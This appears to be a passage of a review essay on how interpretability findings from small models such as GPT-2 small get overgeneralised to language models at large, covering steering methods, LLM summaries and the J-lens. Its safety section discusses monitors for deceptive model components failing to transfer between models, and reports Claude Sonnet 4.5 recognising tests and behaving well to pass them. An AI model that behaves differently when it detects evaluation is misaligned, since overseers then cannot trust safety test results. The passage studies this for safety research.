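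Another reason interpretability researchers keep returning to GPT-2 small is that they already know a lot about it. Someone with a new method for finding circuits can check its results against the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified, which they couldn't do with a model nobody has examined. This helps researchers develop methods, but it also means that evidence accumulates about one model.

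The next table separates the reasons that researchers have documented from those that are only plausible.

| Reason | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Large models need more memory and more engineering | Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe the requirements | Obstacle documented; its effect on researchers' choices inferred |
| Patching takes too long | Tigges and colleagues left two Pythia models out because of cost | Documented for that study |
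| Developers keep parameters secret | GPT-4 and Claude are closed | Documented; irrelevant to the choice among open models |
| A model is popular | *Bias Out-of-the-Box* gives this reason | Documented, but outside interpretability |
| Known circuits allow comparison | Tigges and colleagues and Nainani and colleagues reused the indirect-object task | Practice documented; motive partly inferred |
| Tools and tutorials favour GPT-2 | TransformerLens, a popular software library, was designed for GPT-style models | Conjecture |
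| Small models yield publishable results sooner | None | Conjecture |

The conjecture about tools has probably weakened over time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that TransformerLens and two similar libraries worked on Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their own service, NDIF, keeps large models running on shared machines so that researchers can experiment on the models remotely.

Evidence from another field suggests that the difficulty of studying a large model's internals is only part of the explanation. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined papers that test language models on tasks in areas such as medicine, law and coding. Researchers can usually run these tests by prompting a model through a commercial service, without loading it themselves. The best model in the median paper was still 10.45 points behind the leading model of the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index,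 which combines many benchmarks. That is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

Most of those papers do not give the dates of their experiments, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated them. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The size of the lag is therefore uncertain, but the lag exists even in studies that do not require access to a model's internal values. Price, habit and slow publication could each contribute to it, and the study was not designed to separate their effects.

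### Generic statements in psychology and medicine

Incentives may have more influence on how researchers word a finding than on which model they study. Most of the evidence comes from sciences that study people, where researchers also often generalise from a sample to a whole category.

In *Generic language in scientific communication*, DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues (2019) analysed 1,149 psychology articles and found that 89% described their results with generic statements. Yet 73% of the articles did not mention the participants' race. In a UC Santa Cruz news article (2019), Callanan illustrated the difference between specific and generic wording with the phrases "What the 5-year-olds in this study did" and "What 5-year-olds do". Interpretability researchers make the same change when they turn "GPT-2 small copied the remaining name" into "language models copy the remaining name".

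The 89% figure is not a rate of overgeneralisation, because an article that contains a generic statement may have good evidence for it. Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee (2024), in *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, tried to test whether the evidence justified the wording. They read all 533 prospective studies that four leading medical journals published between January 2022 and May 2023. In 52.5% of them, at least one conclusion or recommendation went beyond the national population studied.

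Peters and colleagues found no sign that broader conclusions came from larger or more varied samples. One would expect such a link if authors matched their conclusions to their evidence. Only 10.2% of the articles that extended their conclusions beyond the population studied reported anything that might support doing so, such as biological similarity between populations. This doesn't show that the conclusions were false, since a drug that works in Britain may well work in Brazil, and doctors who read the article may know why.

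Generic statements appeared in 77% of the articles in the *Lancet* and 12% of those in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association. In its guidelines, the association tells authors to limit conclusions to the population their sample represents. This may explain *JAMA*'s lower figure, although the journals also publish different kinds of study.

Peters and Lemeire, in *Hasty Generalizations Are Pervasive in Experimental Philosophy*, similarly analysed 171 studies published between 2017 and 2023. Experimental philosophers survey people about philosophical questions. About 70% of the papers contained a generic statement about their findings.

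Authors may benefit from broad wording. DeJesus and colleagues asked 1,578 online workers and undergraduates to judge research findings, and they rated findings as more important when the wording was generic. In the medical sample, articles with broader conclusions also received more citations, but the researchers found this only in the journal with the highest citation impact. The correlation has other possible explanations. For instance, studying a common disease might lead to both broad claims and many citations.

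Authors may also overgeneralise without seeking attention. In *Generalization Bias in Science* (2022), Peters, Krauss and Braganza argue that scientists tend to generalise automatically, without first deciding whether the evidence is good enough. If this is right, an interpretability researcher could write "transformers" while thinking only of GPT-2 small, and not notice that the word covers other models.

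Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce..."), in the past tense, and with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied on a five-point scale. On average, they rated the past-tense versions 0.36 points lower than the generic ones and the hedged versions 0.30 points lower. Laypeople interpreted generics more broadly than most scientists did, so the public may misunderstand a scientist who uses one as shorthand.

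The same participants found past-tense conclusions slightly more credible than generic ones, by 0.05 points, and hedged conclusions less credible, by 0.14. If this carries over to interpretability, an author could describe what happened in a particular model without seeming less reliable, whereas adding "may" to a broad claim would make it slightly less credible. Adding "may" also leaves the scope unclear, because a reader of "Transformers may use this circuit" can see that the claim is uncertain but not that the evidence comes from one transformer.

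### How papers about AI state their scope

The closest equivalent to such a count for language-model research is in the audit by Gringras and Salahshoor. They used a language model to classify the conclusions of more than 18,000 papers, based on their titles and abstracts, as being about the models tested or about AI as a class. After correcting for the classifier's errors, they estimated that 52.5% of abstracts contained a conclusion about AI as a class (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%), coincidentally the same figure as in the medical study. In a sample of 231 papers that two people had also coded, a direct count gave 53.2%.

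Their invented example is a study that tests GPT-4o mini, with no reasoning mode or tools, and concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A journalist could shorten this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" without anyone having knowingly said something untrue. Class-level conclusions seem to be getting more common. Without the correction, their odds rose by a factor of 1.23 with each year of publication, which would raise a share of 50% to about 55% in one year.

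The audit did not repeat any experiments, and Gringras and Salahshoor point out that a broad conclusion drawn from an old model might still hold for a new one. They included only papers that measure how well a model does an applied task, which excluded papers about circuits. Interpretability researchers have different reasons for claiming generality. They may believe in the universality hypothesis, or think that models with a shared design are likely to share mechanisms.

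*Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024) is closer to interpretability in subject. It reviewed 206 studies of how people respond to explanations of an AI system's output, to see whether the conclusions went beyond the people tested. It deals with samples of people, so it doesn't address generalisation from one model to another. But someone could easily adapt the design by classifying the scope of each claim in a few hundred interpretability papers, recording which models the researchers examined, and checking whether broader claims came with a wider range of models. No such study appears to exist, so nobody can say what proportion of interpretability papers overgeneralise, or whether they do it more than papers in other fields.

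### Summaries written by language models

Many readers now learn about a paper from a language model's summary. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it was a generic statement, described results in the present tense or recommended an action. A summary overgeneralised if it contained such a conclusion and the original did not.

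ChatGPT-4o gave some of the clearest results. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion, and the table shows how many of ChatGPT-4o's summaries did.

| Text | Number out of 100 with a generalised conclusion |
|---|---|
| Original medical abstracts | 20 |
| Summaries, simple request | 65 |
| Summaries, request to work step by step | 75 |
| Summaries, request to avoid inaccuracies | 80 |

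Across the models, asking for accuracy was associated with nearly twice the odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared language models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles, but the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. If half of the experts' summaries had contained such a conclusion, about 83% of the models' summaries would have contained one.

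The extent of overgeneralisation varied widely between models. Claude's summaries were not significantly broader than the original abstracts, but those from Llama 3.3 70B were much broader. A lower temperature, which makes a model's output less random, also reduced overgeneralisation. Saying that language models exaggerate research findings, without naming the models and settings, would therefore also be an overgeneralisation.

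Some of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted would not matter in a summary of an interpretability paper. In medicine, changing "patients improved" to "patients improve" extends a result from past participants to future ones. But a published model's parameters stay the same, so "GPT-2 small copies the name" is as well supported as "GPT-2 small copied the name", provided the prompts are similar. The damaging change would be from "GPT-2 small" to "transformers" or "language models". Such generics were also the most common way the summaries broadened a quantified claim.

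Peters and Chin-Yee collected their last summaries in March 2025, and developers have since replaced all the models they tested. Newer models still have a related problem. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models about 40 open research questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly classified 98% of the questions as unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers stated this plainly. The models also overstated what related papers had established, though they identified most of these overstatements when separately asked to check their statements against the full papers.

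A model that reads only abstracts may also miss more cautious wording in the discussion section. Thelwall's *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in abstracts and conclusions than in discussions. The study used a language model to rate the strength of the claims, so the result depends partly on how well that model detects hedging.

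Broad wording could also benefit authors if reviewers rely on language models. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) describes a small experiment by Kaneko in which changing only the abstracts of 80 rejected conference papers raised the ratings that three language models gave to the full papers. It is not known whether replacing "GPT-2 small" with "language models" would have the same effect.

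### One claim as later papers describe it

The table compares Olsson and colleagues' original claim about induction heads with how four later papers describe it. The four papers are examples from a large literature, so they can show how a description changes but not how often.

| Paper | Year | How it describes induction heads or the 2022 evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 2022 | They might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers; the evidence for this is not causal |
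| Bansal and colleagues | 2023 | Results from a 66-billion-parameter model support the 2022 argument, without establishing a causal link |
| Crosbie and Shutova | 2024 | They are "an essential mechanism for pattern matching" |
| Yin and Steinhardt | 2025 | The 2022 study covered attention-only models with up to three layers |
| *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* | 2025 | Removing them "wipes out most in-context learning" |

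Only the last of these descriptions is a clear case of overgeneralisation by citation, because it leaves out the size of the models. Readers who know the field mainly through large commercial models will naturally apply it to them. The original abstract contained the necessary warning, but this did not prevent the claim from being stretched beyond its evidence.

Yin and Steinhardt's description of the 2022 study leaves out its larger models. This makes the study's evidence look narrower than it was, and makes model size a more convincing explanation for why the two studies disagree.

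Crosbie and Shutova's wording is stronger than Olsson and colleagues', but they had new evidence for it from their own ablations. "Essential" still seems too strong for InternLM2-20B, which stayed well above chance on the alternating-letters task without its top induction heads. Their title limits the claim to pattern matching, but not to the two models they tested.

Even an exact quotation of the 2022 claim can mislead readers who take "in-context learning" to mean learning a task from examples.

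### Titles and the models behind them

Titles leave the least room for qualifications. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), for example, examines how attention heads work with neurons that promote a particular next token. It reports its main experiments on a GPT-2 model and repeats the analysis in two smaller GPT-2 models and two Pythia models. Repeating the analysis is good practice, but all five models have at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and the word "transformers" in the title also covers models hundreds of times larger.

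The next table compares this title with five others. The papers were chosen to illustrate different relationships between title and evidence, so they are not a representative sample.

| Title | What the title covers | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| *Interpretability in the Wild: a Circuit for Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 small* | One model | GPT-2 small, with a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium |
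| *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* | One family | GPT-2 small and medium, and several Pythia models |
| *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* | Transformers | GPT-2 and Pythia models, up to about 1.5 billion parameters |
| *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* | Transformers | Small models trained on regression problems |
| *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* | Language models | Three models with billions of parameters |
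| *Language Models Represent Space and Time* | Language models | The Llama 2 family, 7 to 70 billion parameters |

The second title is narrower than its evidence, since Gurnee and colleagues also examined Pythia. The last two titles have the same grammatical form, but one is about an algorithm studied in three models, and the other is about stored information studied in a single family that includes a much larger model. Readers can't tell from either title which of these differences matters.

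A generic title doesn't prove that a paper overgeneralises, because the abstract may name the models and the discussion may set out the limits. But people often see only the title, in search results, reference lists and slides. Of these six titles, only the one that ends with "GPT-2 small" identifies the model the circuit came from.

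## Consequences for interpretability research and for safety claims

Overly broad claims do practical damage when people build on them. The best evidence comes from methods for controlling models, because researchers have retested several of them in dozens of models. There is much weaker evidence that overgeneralisation has misdirected the field or made safety measures less reliable.

### Steering methods outside the models that inspired them

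*Steering* means changing a model's behaviour as it runs, usually by altering its internal values, without retraining it. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) retested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The methods' inventors had tried them on only a handful of models.

One method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. It uses the *logit lens*, which converts a model's internal values partway through the calculation into probabilities for the next token, as the model itself does only after its last layer. DoLa's inventors assumed that factual knowledge builds up gradually across the layers, so a true answer should gain more in the later layers than a merely plausible one. DoLa therefore scores each reasonably likely token $x$ by its growth:

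$\text{score}(x) = \log \dfrac{q_L(x)}{q_P(x)}$

where $q_L$ is the probability after the last layer and $q_P$ the probability after a chosen earlier one. Suppose the true answer rises from 1% to 30% and a popular misconception rises from 20% to 35%. The model would normally give the misconception, but DoLa picks the truth, which grew 30-fold while the misconception didn't even double. If both start at 1%, the misconception grows 35-fold and DoLa picks it too.

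Da Silva and colleagues found that correct and incorrect answers typically both stayed improbable and then jumped in probability at the same layer. The original DoLa paper had reported results only for the first Llama family. On TruthfulQA questions with a single right answer, DoLa raised the accuracy of Llama 7B from 26% to 32% and that of Pythia 6.9B from 23% to 26%. Of the other eight models, five showed no change and three got worse, including Qwen 2 72B, which fell from 44% to 39%. Llama 2 7B showed no change, although it has the same developer and nominal size as Llama 7B, which gained most. Part of the original gain came from a scoring flaw. On a different TruthfulQA measure, the published improvement for Llama 7B was from 0.41 to 0.64, but the corrected calculation gave 0.52.

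The other two methods are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. A *function vector* is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task. A *task vector* is the model's whole internal state at one layer after it has read some examples. Researchers insert one of these vectors while the model reads a prompt without examples, then check whether the model performs the task. Da Silva and colleagues used 11 tasks, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. The table shows the share of model-task combinations in which each method recovered a given fraction of the accuracy achieved with five real examples.

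| Method | At least 50% recovered | At least 90% recovered | All recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, tuned | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% | 16% |

With default settings, function vectors fell short of 90% recovery in four out of five combinations. The tuned figures are best-case results, because the researchers tried up to 64 settings at every layer and counted the best one.

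Function vectors also depend on the assumption that a few heads carry information about a task. The original study found that about ten heads were enough in GPT-J. In Mistral 7B, the vector for naming a country's capital had no effect until 128 heads were included, and performance kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads.

Small size doesn't explain most of these failures. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, but DoLa failed in the largest models as well as smaller ones. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' layers, heads, vocabularies and other design features and found no pattern that predicted where steering would fail. They did not run controlled experiments on training data or optimisation, so either could be the cause.

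Steering can also be unreliable within one model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which steering helped on average but had no effect or the opposite effect on some inputs. Testing a method in more models would not have fixed this variation across inputs.

### Whether researchers studied the wrong things

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), a commentary in the magazine AI Frontiers, argues that years of work on mechanistic interpretability have failed to provide insight into how AI behaves because the field was founded on a flawed assumption. This criticism would apply even if every study had used the largest model available.

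Two results give some support to a narrower complaint, that researchers spent years on mechanisms that matter little in capable models, but they don't show that the effort was wasted. Induction heads are the best example, since Yin and Steinhardt's ablations suggest that larger models hardly need them to learn from examples. The survey of 184 papers shows that many researchers were working on weak models at the time. To judge whether the effort was wasted, we would need to know what the same people would have discovered in larger models with the computers and software they had.

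Defenders of interpretability accept part of the criticism. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts answers several sceptical arguments but also urges colleagues to analyse problems that matter, not only toy problems that show off a method. Researchers also used small models to develop many of the tools they now apply to large ones. They scaled sparse autoencoders from a one-layer transformer to Claude 3 Sonnet, and Lieberum and colleagues used established patching methods on Chinchilla. This is a good reply to the charge that small-model work was useless, but it doesn't show that the particular mechanisms found in small models carry over to large ones.

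In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the previous year it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and towards problems whose solution would help make advanced AI safe. The team cited its reflections on the field's successes and failures, and rapid progress in AI, which had made it possible to study new questions experimentally. Near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far off. The team thought its strongest argument was that the new approach looked likely to have more impact.

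The team says it chose the wrong measure of progress in its work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them, largely trying to reproduce a model's internal values more accurately from a small number of features, but nobody knew how much accuracy was enough or what a given improvement would make possible. The team learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built on these features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders had already been shown to work in frontier models, so studying small models can't explain their limited usefulness.

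In its advice on choosing projects, the post leaves toy models and GPT-2 small off its list of good starting points because it is "too easy" to end up studying quirks that will not generalise, though it says there can be great projects there. It also says that most findings about models far from future systems are useful mainly as evidence about which methods work. On that view, a researcher who finds a circuit in GPT-2 small should expect the search procedure to remain useful for longer than the finding itself.

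One commenter on the post objected that important scientific contributions often come from curiosity, and that people can rarely foresee their uses. The team conceded that this might be right and that some researchers should follow their curiosity. They disagree about how many researchers should do so, and the evidence on small models can't settle that question.

### Safety claims that depend on a different model

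Suppose a developer finds the components that a 1-billion-parameter model uses when it gives deceptive answers, and builds a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the corresponding components of a much larger model become active. If the larger model uses other components to deceive people, the monitor won't raise an alarm. The developer would see the same result if the model were honest, so they couldn't tell from the monitor that it had missed the deception.

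The problem is more serious than a modest drop in accuracy. Let $p$ be the chance, before monitoring, that the model is hiding something dangerous, and $d$ the chance that the monitor would detect it. If there are no false alarms, the chance of hidden danger after the monitor stays silent is

$\dfrac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$

With $p$ at 10% and $d$ at 90%, the absence of an alarm lowers the risk to 1.1%. Suppose that 90% is the detection rate in the small model, and that the mechanism has a 50% chance of existing in the large one. If the monitor detects nothing when the mechanism is missing, $d$ falls to 45% and the remaining risk is 5.8%. Raising the detection rate in the small model to 100% would reduce this risk only to 5.3%, whereas establishing that the mechanism exists in the large model would reduce it to 1.1%, even with the detection rate still at 90%.

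A mechanism could be present in the large model but have the opposite effect there, as copy suppression heads do in Pythia compared with GPT-2 small. And if a developer tried to remove a dangerous ability by ablating the components behind it, backup components could restore it. These are plausible risks rather than documented accidents, and there seems to be no public case of a deployed monitor failing because its mechanism came from a smaller model. The closest evidence comes from experiments. For example, Armstrong and colleagues transferred a refusal direction between models, and it barely worked when they had fitted the map between the models on unsuitable prompts.

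Developers can avoid the inference by examining the model they intend to release, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the model's internal values that corresponded to this awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Nanda (2025) noted in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that this simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

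Steering fails in many models, but that matters less here because the researchers could observe its effect in Sonnet 4.5 directly. They still had to generalise from test prompts to ordinary use. Subtracting a direction may also disturb a model in other ways, so 8% isn't necessarily how often the unaltered model would misbehave in a situation it took to be real. But 0% was clearly not a safe estimate, which no study of a smaller model could have shown.

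Even examining the model a claim is about doesn't make a guarantee possible. In *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, an interview Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Nanda said he saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want, though he thought partial understanding could still make models safer. Outsiders can't examine the internal values of closed models, which include the most widely used systems, so they have to rely on what developers choose to report.

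### A broad claim from very capable models

A claim can also go beyond its evidence when the evidence comes from leading models. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain has many specialised processes working separately, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace they can all read. The paper argues that language models have something that functions like this workspace, and takes no position on whether they have experiences.

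Its main tool, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, is a refinement of the logit lens. The logit lens treats a model's internal values as if every layer stored information in the same form, which is a poor assumption in early layers. The J-lens first translates the values from layer $\ell$ with a matrix

$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\dfrac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$

Each entry of $J_\ell$ measures how much a tiny change in one internal value at token $t$ would alter a value after the final layer, at the same token or a later one $t'$. The researchers averaged this over positions in 1,000 prompts. Converting the values translated by $J_\ell$ into token scores gives a list of words the model is disposed to output, now or later. If $J_\ell$ leaves the values unchanged, the J-lens is identical to the logit lens.

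In one experiment, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the J-lens before the model answered. When they swapped the internal pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. The researchers also split a broader representation of each concept into the part the J-lens could express and the remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it worked 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder.

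This is good causal evidence about Claude. The paper reports results for Sonnet 4.5 by default, checks the key ones in Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and includes some analyses of Opus 4.6. With the illustrative correlation of 0.8 used earlier for models of the same family, these four models provide about as much evidence about language models in general as 1.2 unrelated ones. Anthropic's *Global workspace*, a summary for the public, shifts between language models in general and Claude. It describes what "a language model" does without this workspace, then supports the description with experiments on Claude.

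Researchers outside Anthropic have already tested part of the claim. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Nanda reports experiments that he and two junior researchers ran on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Anthropic invited the commentary and shared a draft in advance.

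| Test | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the concept the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to think of a concept during another task | Moderate success |
| Grouping of layers into distinct stages | Similar but less clean |
| Reading and swapping concepts in multilingual prompts | Replicated |
| Recalling a fact in two steps | Ambiguous |
| Poetry and arithmetic | Not replicated |

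Nanda concluded that the core claims had replicated, namely that the model stores intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. He was less sure about the finer details and suspected that some might not generalise between models.

The evidence on two-step recall differs between Claude and Qwen. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might first identify France and then look up Paris. In Claude, at the layers where this step should happen, swapping "France" for another country changed the answer more effectively than swapping "Paris" did, which suggests that the model used France as a step. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better, so the effect of swapping "France" could arise merely because the model represents France and Paris in similar ways. Nanda thought his questions might have been too easy, and that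 the failures on poetry and arithmetic could be due to his team's mistakes or to Qwen being a weaker model. Until someone tests these possibilities, the arithmetic result can be claimed only for Claude.

Other contributors to the commentary differed in how widely they applied the finding. Dehaene and Naccache, whose neuroscience research inspired the study, asked whether Claude has a conscious workspace. Butlin and three co-authors wrote that there is "no reason to think that these features are unique to Claude". That expectation is sensible because other developers train similar models in similar ways, but it is weaker than evidence that other models have the features.

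Further tests should be fairly easy. Nanda's team found that 25 short prompts were enough to build a working J-lens, and built one for a model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight processors, though they didn't check it thoroughly. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* page offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Having a lens for a model removes much of the work of testing whether the model has a workspace, though the lens itself isn't evidence of one. For methods this easy to apply, there is little reason to study a small open model and extrapolate to a large one.

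The J-lens also has limits as a safety tool that testing it on more models wouldn't remove. Nanda expects it to suggest explanations an auditor hadn't considered for strange behaviour. He also expects many false positives, and doesn't think it will reliably flag everything important.

### Claiming too little

Researchers can make the opposite mistake by taking a weak model's failure as evidence about strong ones. Samuel Bowman called this *underclaiming* in 2022 and warned against judging current systems by the failures of older, weaker ones. Such a judgement would have been badly wrong for Chinchilla, whose smaller versions did no better than guessing on multiple-choice questions that the full-size model mostly got right.

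The J-lens could easily become another example of overgeneralisation. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The main test measured how highly each lens ranked the token that the model went on to predict. This favours a lens that shows the final answer early, whereas the J-lens is supposed to reveal steps on the way to it. But the J-lens also did worse at predicting later tokens, which is closer to its purpose.

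This is useful evidence about GPT-2, and the post limits its result to the models tested. It also cites earlier work suggesting that the logit lens works unusually well in GPT-2, which would make it hard to beat there. None of the tests looked for a workspace, and a model with 120 million parameters might well lack one of the abilities associated with it, since Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that larger Claude models tended to be better at holding a concept in mind on request. Concluding from these results that the J-lens doesn't work in Claude would be as careless a generalisation from small models to large ones as assuming that Claude contains GPT-2's circuits.

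Overstating how well a safeguard works and understating a model's abilities can both lead developers to take too few precautions. A developer might wrongly believe that a monitor works in a new model, or conclude from a network trained on four-letter strings that language models can't really reason. Wording every claim pessimistically is therefore not cautious, because it can lead developers to underestimate what a model can do.

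Dismissing small-model work outright would have had drawbacks too. The logit lens dates from a 2020 blog post about GPT models that were tiny by current standards. Methods derived from it include DoLa, which failed in most of the models that Da Silva and colleagues tried, and the J-lens, which revealed unspoken intermediate steps in Claude. Nobody could have predicted from the original post which of these would work in larger models, so people had to try both.

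## How authors and reviewers can check and correct the scope of a claim

Authors and reviewers can check whether a claim goes further than the experiments behind it, even though nobody can yet predict which findings from small models will hold in larger ones. The check has five steps, and the first four need no computing power.

1. Underline every general statement in the title, abstract and conclusion. These include generic statements such as "transformers do X" and causal ones such as "design A produces B".
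2. Beside each statement, list the models behind it, with their sizes, families and seeds, and the prompts the researchers used.
3. Write down how those models and prompts differ from the ones the statement covers. If it compares two groups of models, also write down every way in which the groups differ from each other.
4. Check that the researchers measured the thing the statement names.
5. Narrow the statement until it fits the evidence, or run the test that would support it as it stands.

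### A worked example

Interpretability researchers often assume that circuits get harder to isolate as models grow. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the design of the attention heads matters more than size. In a standard transformer, each head has its own *queries*, which determine what it looks for, *keys*, which determine what it matches them against, and *values*, which determine what it copies. In *grouped-query attention*, several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. If a layer has $h$ heads and $n_{kv}$ sets, the number of heads sharing each set is

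$r = \dfrac{h}{n_{kv}}$

Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 28 attention heads and four sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set. All the Qwen2.5 models in the study share keys and values between heads, but the Pythia models do not.

Venkatesh ablated attention heads one after another, starting with the most important, until a model had lost 80% of its performance on a task. The three tasks were identifying the indirect object, continuing a repeated random sequence, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. Qwen2.5 models lost that much after one to six ablations, while Pythia models did so after two to 135.

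The paper makes general statements in its title and abstract. The full title contrasts architecture with scale and ends with "Large Language Models". In the abstract, Venkatesh writes that grouped-query attention "produces circuits that are far more concentrated", and later concludes that "architecture drives this difference". Both claims are causal, and neither limits which models it covers.

The evidence comes from three Pythia models, with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. Venkatesh used 500 sentences per model for the indirect-object task, but only 20 to rank the heads. The other tasks used 200 random sequences and 493 facts.

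The largest of these models is far smaller than the leading ones, but the comparison between the two families is a bigger problem. Each attention design appears in only one family, and the families also differ in training data, tokeniser and training recipe. Any of these could explain the result, and testing more sizes of Pythia and Qwen2.5 wouldn't show which one does. For factual recall, the prompts also differed, with Pythia models completing sentences and Qwen2.5 models answering questions. Even the condition that Venkatesh calls "shared" used facts shared only within a family, 84 for Pythia and 230 for Qwen2.5.

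The fourth step shows a problem with the counts. Heads in a Qwen2.5 group share their values, so an ablation that sets those values to zero disables six or seven heads at once, while in a Pythia model it disables only one. The table converts the Qwen2.5 counts into heads. It lists the models in order of size, and the last column gives the most heads that the ablations could have disabled.

| Task | Pythia, heads ablated | Qwen2.5, ablations | Qwen2.5, heads disabled |
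|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 7, 6, 7 |
| Repeated sequence | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 | 14, 36, 42 |
| Facts known to the whole family | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 | 7, 6, 7 |
| Facts known to each model | 135, 36, 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 7, 6, 7 |

The indirect-object circuit is smaller in Pythia than in Qwen2.5 at every size when counted in heads. The result for repeated sequences may also reverse, although this is less certain because several of the six ablations could have hit the same group. Qwen2.5 keeps a large advantage at every size on facts that every model in a family knew, but only at the two smaller sizes when each model is tested on the facts it knew itself. A group could arguably count as a single component, since its heads all copy from the same values. Venkatesh could test how much the choice of unit matters, without a new model, by ablating Pythia's heads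 in batches of six or seven.

The last row is also hard to reconcile with the words "not scale". On facts that each model knew, the number of ablations in Pythia fell from 135 to 4 as the models grew. The figure of 135 is odd, because the smallest Pythia model has only 144 heads. That model keeps more than a fifth of its accuracy until nearly all its heads are gone, so it may not depend much on attention heads for this task.

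It is also unclear whether the ablations broke a circuit or the whole model. In the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the group of heads whose removal did the most damage was in the first layer, and it was the same group for the indirect-object and factual-recall tasks. Later layers build on the first layer's output, so removing a quarter or half of its heads could damage almost any ability. Venkatesh found that ablating random heads in the middle layers did no harm, but this shows only that the first layer differs from the middle ones. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the ablation made the wrong name score higher than the right one. A model producing nonsense would probably favour neither name, so some of the processing had survived. Measuring the model's loss on ordinary text after the ablation would help settle the question, as would removing the same group during the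 repeated-sequence task.

Venkatesh's text and tables also disagree. The text says that factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B "requires eight ablations to break", but the table gives one, as does another sentence in the same section. For the first layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the text attributes an accuracy of 0.017 to ablating one group, while the table attributes it to ablating every head in the layer. These discrepancies affect the claim that factual recall undergoes a "discrete phase transition" between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. If one ablation is correct for the smallest model, the location of the key group changes between the models but the number of ablations needed does not. And with only one model below the supposed transition and two above it, readers cannot tell a sudden jump from gradual change.

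Venkatesh deserves credit for the limitations section, which acknowledges that the study can't fully separate architecture from training. It says that isolating the effect would take matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. The paper is also a single-author preprint, so errors of this kind may disappear in review. But the limitation didn't reach the title or the causal sentences. The data support something closer to this:

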